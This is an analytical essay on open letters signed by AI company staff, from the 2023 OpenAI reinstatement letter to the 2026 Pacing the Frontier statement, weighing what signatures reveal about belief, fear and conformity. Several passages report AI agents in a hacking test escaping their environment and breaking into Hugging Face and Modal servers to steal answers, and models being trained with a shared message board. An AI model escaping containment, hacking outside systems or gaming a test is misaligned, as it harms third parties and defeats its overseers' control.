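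McCauley described a different source of pressure. She testified that, after the dismissal, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account of the calls is secondhand, and she had voted to dismiss Altman. If the reports were accurate, many employees first heard about the crisis from two popular men who would be their bosses again if the letter worked. Such calls would be closer to campaigning than to threats, but they would have given employees another reason to think Altman would remember who had helped.

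By Monday, signing was also less risky than not signing. The directors could hardly punish several hundred people if they won, and Microsoft was offering all of them jobs. If Altman won, the few employees who had not signed would stand out. Signing therefore became safer as the list grew, even for employees nobody had pressed to sign. Those who passed their threshold this way might truthfully have reported feeling no pressure.

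### Anger at an unexplained dismissal

The simplest explanation of the letter is that staff meant it, because the board had dismissed a successful chief executive and would not tell them why. According to SemiAnalysis, the board had not explained the decision even inside the company. The Decoder reported that the signers made the same complaint. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* described Murati's sworn testimony that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Shear, the new interim chief executive, promised to investigate the dismissal, which suggests that the directors had not given a convincing account of it.

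Under oath in October 2025, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent. The signers quoted the remark in their letter as a reason they had lost confidence in the board. Toner may have meant only that a non-profit founded to protect humanity should be willing to close its business if that was the safer course. But people who had spent years building the business must have heard it as indifference to them and their work.

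The messages of support that employees posted on Saturday night are good evidence that their anger was real, because they came before there was a letter to sign and before Microsoft had offered staff jobs. But the messages were public, so they are weaker evidence than private ones would be, and the share sale was already in danger by then.

The directors had reasons for the dismissal. According to Fortune, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The staff heard almost none of this in November 2023, so their signatures are evidence of what they thought given what the board had told them. Their view might have changed if they had read Sutskever's memo. They still had a good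 case against the board's handling of the dismissal. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman removed, later conceded under oath that the process had been rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience.

Murati and Sutskever knew more than almost anyone about the accusations against Altman. Sutskever had collected them in a memo, and most of its screenshots had come from Murati. Both signed the letter, and The Information named Sutskever in its headline item before seven on Monday morning. They signed for reasons other than doubt about the evidence. At the trial, Murati still maintained that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job, and Sutskever stood by having written the memo. But a colleague who saw their names on the letter could reasonably have inferred that they found the evidence weak. The theory of information cascades describes people who copy the judgements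 of others, but any who followed Murati and Sutskever copied a judgement that the two had never made.

### Signing to keep the company alive

According to CTech, Sutskever testified at the trial that he changed sides because he believed OpenAI "would be destroyed" if he did not. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and neither of them claimed that Altman had done nothing wrong.

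There are reasons to believe them. Both now run their own AI companies and don't need Altman's goodwill, and both gave testimony unfavorable to him. But wanting to save the company is a more respectable motive than giving in to colleagues, and The Irish Times reported at the time that staff were pressing Sutskever to change sides. He also had money at stake. He valued his holding at about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though he said under oath in 2025 that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. His reasons could easily have overlapped, and he may not know how much each one counted.

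Sutskever's case shows how much a private belief depends on the question. By his own testimony, he would have voted yes in a secret ballot that Monday on whether Altman should return, if the likely alternative was the end of the company. He would presumably have voted no if asked whether Altman was honest enough to lead OpenAI. The letter's demand matched the first question, but many readers have treated it as an answer to the second.

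The threat to leave for Microsoft was more obviously tactical. Each signature made it more believable that OpenAI would lose most of its staff if the directors held out, which made the directors more likely to give in and the signers less likely to have to move. Even someone who disliked Microsoft could therefore sign as the best way to avoid going there. The signers also didn't commit to leaving, writing only that they "may choose to resign". So the threat may have been a bluff, as anonymous comments in Business Insider suggested, even if staff sincerely wanted Altman back.

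Employees who worried about safety had their own tactical reason to sign the letter. OpenAI's board, unusually, had no legal obligation to shareholders. If the staff moved to Microsoft, largely the same people would build similar models for a listed company without such a board. A safety researcher could dislike Altman's priorities, think the directors had been right to act, and still sign to keep OpenAI's researchers under some kind of non-profit control.

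That choice meant losing the existing directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she had worried afterwards that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left, according to The Mendocino Voice. She was not a neutral witness, since Musk's lawyers called her and she was one of the former employees who had asked to be heard in the case a year earlier, in the filing covered by Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Still, her concern is credible, because the change of directors that the letter had asked for was a clear loss for anyone who valued the old board's expertise.

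### What the 97% agreed on

Because 97% of staff signed, the estimate of staff support depends almost entirely on s, the share of signers who privately agreed. Unless at least 362 of the 747 signers signed against their own view, a majority of staff thought Altman should return and the directors should leave. Nothing in the evidence suggests that so many did. If 30% of staff had signed without agreeing, which is roughly the gap between public and private answers in Asch's experiments, two thirds of staff would still have agreed.

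Support for saving the company was probably even broader. Sutskever, Murati and Aschenbrenner all had serious complaints, two about Altman and one about the letter, but none of them wanted the directors to stay on and let OpenAI collapse. Money, loyalty to colleagues, anger at the board and concern for the mission were all reasons to save it, so an outsider can be fairly sure that staff wanted to do so while having little idea which motive drove them.

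The letter is almost no evidence of what staff believed about the dangers of AI, because nobody asked them about it. It is slightly better evidence about their trust in their employer, since few people fight to restore a chief executive they think is reckless. But at least two senior people, Sutskever and Murati, distrusted Altman and fought for his return anyway.

The letter would show that staff put their company above its charter, which says that OpenAI's first duty is to humanity, only if the signers had thought that OpenAI's collapse would make the world safer. Many could reasonably have thought the opposite, since its researchers were about to move to Microsoft. Sutskever, whose worry about AI nobody seriously doubts, said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. Altman's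 dismissal was not a clear test of attitudes to safety either. Toner and McCauley mostly described a problem of honesty and oversight, which McCauley thought would matter more as AI became more dangerous.

The harsher interpretation is right that OpenAI's structure gave a small board the power to overrule the business for the sake of the mission, and that the directors used it without persuading the people they needed. Employees with strong fears about AI had no way to support the board's authority without appearing to support its conduct that week, and hardly any of them tried. At least two of the three people known by name to have refused to sign came from the superalignment team, though Sutskever, who led it, signed. Three names are far too few to show that worried employees refused more often than others.

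## Letters that staff had reason to fear signing

The OpenAI employees who signed the November 2023 letter were asking for the return of a boss whom many expected to work for again. Employees who sign a letter that management dislikes, by contrast, annoy the people who set their pay and can dismiss them, so s, the share of signers who privately agree with the letter, should be close to 100%. Fear makes n, the share of non-signers who agree, much harder to guess.

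### Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon plan to analyse drone footage with machine learning, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Their letter asked Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Press reports that spring counted more than 3,000 signatures, later nearly 4,000, and about a dozen resignations. Google let the contract expire and published its AI Principles, which ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and technologies designed to cause harm.

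The small number of resignations is weak evidence about the other signers. Google said within weeks that it would not renew the contract, so most of them never had to choose between their job and their principles.

In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A Google employee deciding whether to sign a letter in 2026 could see that the 2018 protest had worked, but that the company had reversed its promise seven years later. This may have made signing seem less worth the risk, even to people who opposed military work as strongly as the 2018 signers had.

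### Right to Warn

Thirteen people signed Right to Warn in June 2024, and their choices about giving their names were much what one would expect if staff feared their employers. Seven gave their names, and six of them had already left the companies concerned. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, and people who had left the company still had something to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, he said OpenAI had asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause barring him from criticising the company, and that he would lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) within 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he refused.

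Like Aschenbrenner's refusal of his equity, this is much stronger evidence of distrust than a signature. Anyone who accepted the terms would have had trouble explaining why in public. Current staff who learned of the clause also had a reason to keep quiet, because nearly everyone leaves a company eventually.

OpenAI promised to change the policy after the news site Vox reported on it. Mowshowitz objected that the company had only said it did not intend to enforce the old agreements. In The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, Jacob Hilton, another former employee who signed, gave OpenAI credit for the change but said staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages. Some former employees no longer believed Altman. Fortune (2025) quoted a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic,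 accused Altman of lying to staff about what he had known of the agreements.

The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed because he thinks AI could be an existential threat and that any lab building it must prove itself worthy of public trust. He also wanted to make clear that the demands applied to every lab, not only OpenAI.

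At least one of the thirteen signers, Nanda, had not seen anything dangerous and simply wanted the right to speak before he needed it. Platformer found the accusations thin. It noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements might forbid them to say more. That may be so, but people with Nanda's motive would have written an equally thin letter.

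Some employees who worried about AI had a reason other than fear not to sign. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signers they were making "a serious error". He thought whistleblower protections were sensible and public discussion of the risks was critically important, but he objected to the demand that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. He thought this would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged best, and that leaks from frontier labs could be dangerous. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signers, also had doubts about that demand. A narrower text would probably have attracted more names, so the small number of signers partly reflects what the drafters asked for.

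OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signers had asked for a *verifiably* anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Staff who use their employer's hotline have to trust the employer not to trace them, and OpenAI's staff had just learned what the company had been asking departing colleagues to sign.

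### We Will Not Be Divided

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time. The signers of We Will Not Be Divided accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They said the letter was meant to show staff at rival companies that they were not alone, which is what Chwe meant by creating common knowledge.

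The number of signatories grew quickly. Axios counted more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 from OpenAI by 5:30 p.m. in California on Thursday 26 February. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* later reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. By the time TechRadar wrote about the letter, the total was almost a thousand.

At one count, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, but Google's signing rate was much lower. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees, so about 0.3% had signed. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so at least 0.9% had signed. OpenAI's higher rate doesn't show that its staff cared more, because most Alphabet employees don't build AI models and many may never have heard of the letter.

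Rates this low are also consistent with almost any level of support. Assuming nobody who disagreed signed, the share of staff who agreed is the signing rate divided by the chance that an employee who agreed would sign. If one in ten of the OpenAI employees who agreed signed, about 9% of staff agreed, but if only one in fifty signed, nearly half of staff agreed. The chance of signing depends on how afraid people were, whether they saw the letter in time, and whether they thought another name would matter, and the list doesn't show any of these.

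When Engadget counted the signers, roughly half had withheld their names. The letter can still serve its purpose, because a Google engineer who wants to know whether people at OpenAI would resist needs a reliable count more than a list of names. But the count is only as reliable as the organisers' checks. It is also hard to tell from an anonymous signature what the person feared. Some may have worried less about Google or OpenAI than about the government, which was threatening to punish Anthropic for taking the same position.

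OpenAI's signers probably faced less risk from management soon after the letter came out. That Friday, Altman told employees in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, so anyone at OpenAI who signed after reading it was agreeing with the chief executive. The signers Engadget counted included those from the letter's first day and were mostly from Google, so the anonymous half is better evidence of caution at Google than at OpenAI.

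The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement kept both limits. WrittenlyHub reported that two OpenAI researchers, one of whom worked on alignment, publicly criticised the deal. They took a greater risk than the letter's signers because they were objecting to something their employer had already done. Google kept negotiating over classified military work, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter to Pichai. The signers had hoped that staff at the two companies could defend the same limits together. The letter may have helped secure Altman's promise, but it did not stop either company from doing business with the Pentagon.

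### Job titles instead of names at Amazon

In November 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a letter on AI that listed its 1,235 signers by job title, and often by department, but not by name. The group demanded no AI powered by dirty energy, no AI without a say for employees, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. None of these demands concerns AI escaping human control, so the letter is about safety only in a broad sense.

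Listing titles lets readers see that applied scientists and principal engineers signed, as well as warehouse pickers and a Whole Foods cashier, which ordinary anonymous signatures would hide. When everyone is listed the same way, nobody stands out by withholding a name. Readers therefore can't learn anything about individual signers here from the share who are anonymous, which is a rough measure of fear in the other letters.

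The details signers gave about themselves are slightly more revealing. Many entered only "SDE", Amazon's abbreviation for a software development engineer, which could describe thousands of people. One picker named a warehouse in Georgia and gave three years of service, and one director named the executive in charge of their part of the company. A manager could probably identify both. Either these two were less afraid than the other signers or they didn't think about being identified.

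*More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) gave Amazon's workforce as about 1.53 million, which makes the signing rate 0.08%. Measured against Amazon's 350,000 corporate staff, the rate would be under 0.4%, but that is an overestimate because many signers had warehouse and delivery jobs. Some were drivers who named a delivery contractor as their employer. Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before, and Reuters had reported that the total could reach 30,000, so office staff had good reason to keep their names off a list that a manager could search.

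Amazon's spokesperson called the claim that the company had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false". On the lost jobs, he referred Paoli to a memo about how quickly AI was changing the world.

### What has happened to people who organised or spoke

Employers have punished some of the people behind staff letters. In June 2022 SpaceX employees circulated a letter that called the public behaviour of the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, a distraction and an embarrassment. SpaceX dismissed several of the organisers within days. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board later accused it of illegally dismissing eight employees over the letter, and SpaceX sued to have the board's structure declared unconstitutional. In April 2020 Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two leaders of the climate group that would publish the 2025 letter, after they criticised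 conditions in its warehouses. Amazon said they had broken company policies. The board's staff found the dismissals illegal, and Amazon settled the case in 2021.

These companies dismissed people who had written, circulated or led something, which is easier to justify and frightens more people than dismissing hundreds of signers. Signing a critical letter early is therefore riskier, because the first ten people to sign may be taken for its organisers, while the 700th is fairly safe. An early signature is therefore better evidence of belief than a late one.

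Companies can also retaliate against a whole team. Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which a company cuts back the work of idealistic employees, they speak out, and the company then dissolves their team in a reorganisation and declares safety to be everyone's job. An employee who has seen this happen may keep quiet to protect colleagues and a research budget, even if their own job is secure.

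The dismissals that most alarmed AI safety researchers were those of three OpenAI safety staff around the start of October 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Of the three people dismissed, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped to lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

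OpenAI immediately said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After they published their letter, it added that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what each person had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

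The three gave more detail. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she lost her job over access to an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They said she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a shared commitment to keep AI models easy to monitor. He said that board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

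The two sides seem to agree on most of what happened. Korbak talked to METR, Wang opened the email, and Balesni shared material outside the company. They disagree about whether this broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the firings. Both have an interest in their own version, since carelessness would reflect badly on the researchers and silencing critics would reflect badly on the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. That fits the researchers' account but doesn't prove it, because many of their colleagues also post about safety and still work at OpenAI.

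No one has suggested that OpenAI dismissed them for signing a petition. They mentioned with some pride that Wang had coined the term "pacing", which became the title of a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed and OpenAI supported. The dismissals happened too late to explain why signers hid their names in 2024 or in February 2026. They matter most for the next letter, and more for its organisers than for its signers.

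According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. People outside the companies organised both of the large letters of 2026, so an employee who helps with such a letter has to exchange messages with outsiders. Anonymous signers therefore also depend on nobody at the company reading those messages.

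Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, why it was a reason for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Ignoring staff may discourage them from speaking up as much as punishing them would, and it leaves less evidence.

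The fear seems justified for organisers and for staff who deal with outside groups, but there is much less evidence of danger for someone who only adds their name to a long list. Employees may still be afraid, because they have to decide whether to sign without knowing why their colleagues lost their jobs. Korbak and colleagues complained that if staff could now be dismissed for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, everyone had to guess what was allowed.

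### When colleagues approve of dissent

Even when management hates a letter, some employees may sign it without believing it, because they also care what close colleagues think, and some teams respect dissent. A safety researcher may lose more by being the only one in the group who didn't sign than by irritating an executive they rarely meet. In that case, signing is the conformist choice, and the share of signers who believe the letter may be well below 100%.

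Achiam wrote in 2024 that people at the labs who cared about the dangers of AI had always been free to discuss them in public, with lab leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Korbak and colleagues, who had much less reason to flatter OpenAI, also wrote that they could disagree openly until they were dismissed. Mowshowitz doubted that staff were as free as Achiam thought, because OpenAI's employees didn't talk in public as though they were. Achiam and Mowshowitz could both be right if staff spoke freely about the dangers of AI in general but were more careful when discussing their own employer.

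SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, made the objection when she defended the dismissals of 2022, telling staff that the letter's organisers had made employees feel bullied into signing something that did not reflect their views. Her claim should count for little on its own, because a company that has just dismissed the organisers has every reason to make it. But workers in the union case had made the same complaint to judges under oath, so it isn't far-fetched.

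Approval from colleagues can give a frightened employee who agrees with the letter the courage to sign, which brings the signing rate closer to the true level of support. It makes signatures less sincere only when it leads someone who disagrees with the letter to sign, and that person has to fear colleagues more than management. This is most likely in a small team where nearly everyone has signed, and least likely in a company of 200,000 where hardly anyone has.

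The objection that people sign to win approval also applies mainly to named signatures, since anonymous ones earn little. The four OpenAI employees who signed Right to Warn anonymously may have told a few friends, but they had a lot to lose if identified. However, there were only four of them, and letters that people are afraid to sign usually get few signatures.

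## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* was probably the least risky letter AI company staff have had the chance to sign. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within a day of its publication on 28 July 2026. Supporters at those two companies therefore had little reason to fear their managers, so it is easier to see what else influenced who signed. Seventy signers left comments, and many of them had quite different things in mind.

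### Tools for a slowdown

The statement is about 150 words long. The signers write that AI could make the future much better, "but that outcome is not guaranteed", and that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing and training their own successors. The signers see a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

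The signers don't ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly described the statement as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In August, US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to three chief executives. His letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in a follow-up post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described the request fairly accurately as a call for "a pause button", but used it to support his own demand that the companies pause at once.

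The signers also did not specify the tools. Nolan reported that some experts wanted something like nuclear arms control, in which each side can check that the others are complying. Lauren Deason, who evaluates models at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he and most of the signers he knew meant a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Someone who wants AI research to move more slowly than it did in July 2026 could also sign the statement.

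### The breach a week earlier

On 21 July, a week before publication, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It had been using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. Nolan reported that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. According to Axios, the models also hacked Modal Labs, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

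News of the breach could have added many signatures that the same text would not have attracted a month earlier. Mowshowitz said the breach had changed his view of whether slowing down was premature. But only one of the 70 commenters, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned it. The others who gave reasons mostly described a longer trend. Stephanie Chan of Google said she had repeatedly been surprised over several years. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month.

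The comments suggest that the breach was not the main reason most people signed, but they can't settle the question. None of the 15 commenters from OpenAI mentioned the breach, and they may have been reluctant to bring up their employer's worst recent failure in public.

### Names and anonymous entries

Most of the early signers joined before the public could see the text. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, noted talk on Tuesday morning of a petition circulating at the labs. By the afternoon, the organisers had published it with more than 1,100 names. Of the 20 signers at the top of the page, eight are from Anthropic, four each from OpenAI and Google, three from Meta, and one from Thinking Machines.

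The organisers listed the best-known people first and nearly all the anonymous entries last, so the public list can't show whether the recruiters signed after the chief scientists.

The share of anonymous signatories differs a good deal between employers in the copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on the day of publication.

| Employer | Signatures, 28 July | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
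| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others, mostly smaller labs | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

Google had the highest share of signers who withheld their names, as one would expect if people do so when they are unsure that management approves. Mowshowitz recorded endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Google. Google's share was still lower than in February, when roughly half the signers of We Will Not Be Divided, most of them from Google, withheld their names. Signing a request to the government for tools was presumably less risky than signing a letter against a contract that Google was negotiating.

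Fear of management can't explain the rest of the table. Meta didn't endorse the statement either, as far as Mowshowitz recorded, yet only 18% of its signers were anonymous. With only 62 signers, chance could move that figure by ten points, but hardly by enough to reach Google's 35%. Because so few people at Meta signed, those who did may have been unusually committed. Anthropic's anonymous share is higher than OpenAI's even though Anthropic's chief executive signed, so many of its 128 anonymous signers were probably hiding their names from someone other than their managers. They may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online, problems with a future employer, or, if they were in the US on a visa, attention from the government.

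Some signatories had taken positions on earlier letters. Achiam had objected to one of the demands in Right to Warn but signed this statement, which suggests that staff shouldn't be divided into those who sign letters and those who don't. Nanda, who had signed Right to Warn, and Leike, who apparently refused to sign the OpenAI letter of 2023, also signed. So did Korbak, Wang and Balesni, under their own names, about two months before OpenAI dismissed them.

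### How many could have signed

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask published signing rates that Mowshowitz reproduced:

- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567, or 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
- Google and Google DeepMind: 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, which can count an entry twice if the name appears in it twice. That error is small. The headcounts are a bigger problem because they come from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs. They can include contractors and former employees with outdated profiles, and they miss employees without one. They also include sales, legal and office staff, whom the organisers may have made little effort to reach.

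Google's figure is the least reliable. The 10,219 appears to be Google DeepMind's headcount, but the signers include people from across Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. If all of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees could have signed, the rate was about 0.1%. The 1.9% rate is correct only if every signer worked at DeepMind, so DeepMind's true rate is probably lower.

Better headcounts would not change the main result. If half of the Anthropic profiles belonged to former employees or people who never worked there, about 80% of employees would still not have signed. The ranking of the three companies would probably stay the same too, since Anthropic's signing rate is three times OpenAI's. The ranking is harder to interpret, because nobody has published how many people at each company received the text before it came out.

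### Growth after publication

The list grew slowly once it was public. It had 1,224 names when Mowshowitz wrote about it on 29 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. About six in seven of those 1,324 people had signed by the end of the first day, most of them before the list was public. The most prominent late signer was Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence. His name is missing from the copy of 28 July but was on the list by 30 July, when Notebookcheck mentioned him.

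The slow growth in signatures after 29 July is surprising if signatures strongly attract more signatures. By that date, an employee at any of the four big companies could see more than a thousand colleagues and competitors on the list, including several chief scientists. Anyone willing to sign once a thousand others had could have done so immediately, but fewer than 200 people signed in five days. At OpenAI, the number of signatures had risen from 330 to only 394 by October, even though the company had endorsed the statement.

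A cascade may have happened earlier, while the text was going round in private, but there is no record of it. The slow growth afterwards could also be because the organisers had already asked nearly everyone likely to agree, or because supporters thought one more name would add nothing, like the students in Hong Kong who became less likely to march when they learned that many others were going.

Later events also did little to raise the number of signers. In August, people learned that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Mowshowitz wrote that many people had become far more alarmed. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, still put the number of signers at more than 1,300 in September. The figure is rounded, so a few dozen more people may have signed, but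 no surge followed the news. A staff petition mostly records opinion in the days its organisers are asking for signatures.

### What seventy signers said

Signers could add a comment, but only 70 of them, or 6%, did. According to the site, they commented "in a personal capacity", but 65 gave their names, so their comments are public statements that their employers can see. The comments also overrepresent some companies. More than a fifth of Meta's signers left one, compared with 4% or 5% at Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps because the few people who signed at Meta felt more need to explain themselves. Even so, the comments are much more informative than the number of signatures.

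About half a dozen commenters want AI development to slow down now or soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". David Clyde feared every path without a negotiated slowdown.

Roughly three times as many want the option of slowing down but do not say that anyone should use it yet. Jeremy Hadfield thinks the present pace is not yet dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that people may never need and that could do more harm than good if designed badly. Jason Wolfe also thought it might never be needed, but considered it urgent to start building the capacity. Song and Bennett flatly disagree about whether a slowdown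 has downsides, but their signatures count equally.

Some who endorsed the statement with reservations worried about the remedy, like Krisciunas, who distrusts governments. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into too few hands, but he signed because he considers inventing a mechanism in a crisis "a sure way to get a bad mechanism". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced ones out of sight. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic supports slowing down but defines it as moving more effort into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research and development.

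More than half of the comments take no clear position on whether or when to slow down. Teddy Lee of Anthropic, for example, wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives. Such comments show that their writers take the subject seriously but reveal little about their views on policy.

The signers disagree just as much about the danger. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, compared facing a superintelligence to a chess game that people would lose. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the models' advanced hacking abilities and worried instead about attacks on poorly protected hospitals. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely. In a statement that Mowshowitz quoted, Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, though he called the number very approximate.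 An anonymous signer from Google would rather people tried to understand AI first "even if the risk is very low".

Probably few of the commenters invented their reservations. Someone signing to please a chief executive would have no reason to add that the idea might do more harm than good. But signers might exaggerate their reservations for a different audience. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, assured "my accelerationist followers" (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) that the pause would not last forever.

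The five anonymous comments offer a small check on whether people wrote more mildly under their own names. In one, from Anthropic, the writer is terrified that society is not prepared, a stronger fear than most comments express. The other four express no more alarm than the named comments. Five comments are too few to prove anything, but they give no sign that the named signers were hiding much more serious concerns.

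The signers' shared belief is therefore narrower than the headlines suggested. They agree that the world might need to slow automated AI research and that it would be better to prepare for that. This is still a substantial point of agreement between a head of pretraining and a chief scientist. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He can vouch only for his acquaintances, but nothing in the comments contradicts him if "sincere" means agreeing with the 150-word statement, not with each other.

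### When the boss signs

A chief executive's signature can lead more staff to sign by making it safe to sign, by lending authority to the claim, or by suggesting that the company expects them to sign. Of these reasons, only the company's apparent expectation makes signatures insincere.

If staff felt pressure to sign, it would most likely show at Anthropic, where the signers included Amodei and several other co-founders, such as Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan. The company announced, "We support this petition", and had already called in June for a way to coordinate a pause. But about nine in ten of its staff, as counted on LinkedIn, did not sign. Far more should have signed if they had expected anyone to notice or mind their absence. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter there, when abstaining was conspicuous and the company's future seemed to depend on it.

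The 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic are further evidence against pressure from above, because someone trying to impress Amodei would have no reason to sign anonymously. There could still have been pressure within particular teams. A safety researcher whose whole group had signed may have felt more pressure than an accountant who had barely heard of the letter, but the list rarely shows which team a signer belongs to.

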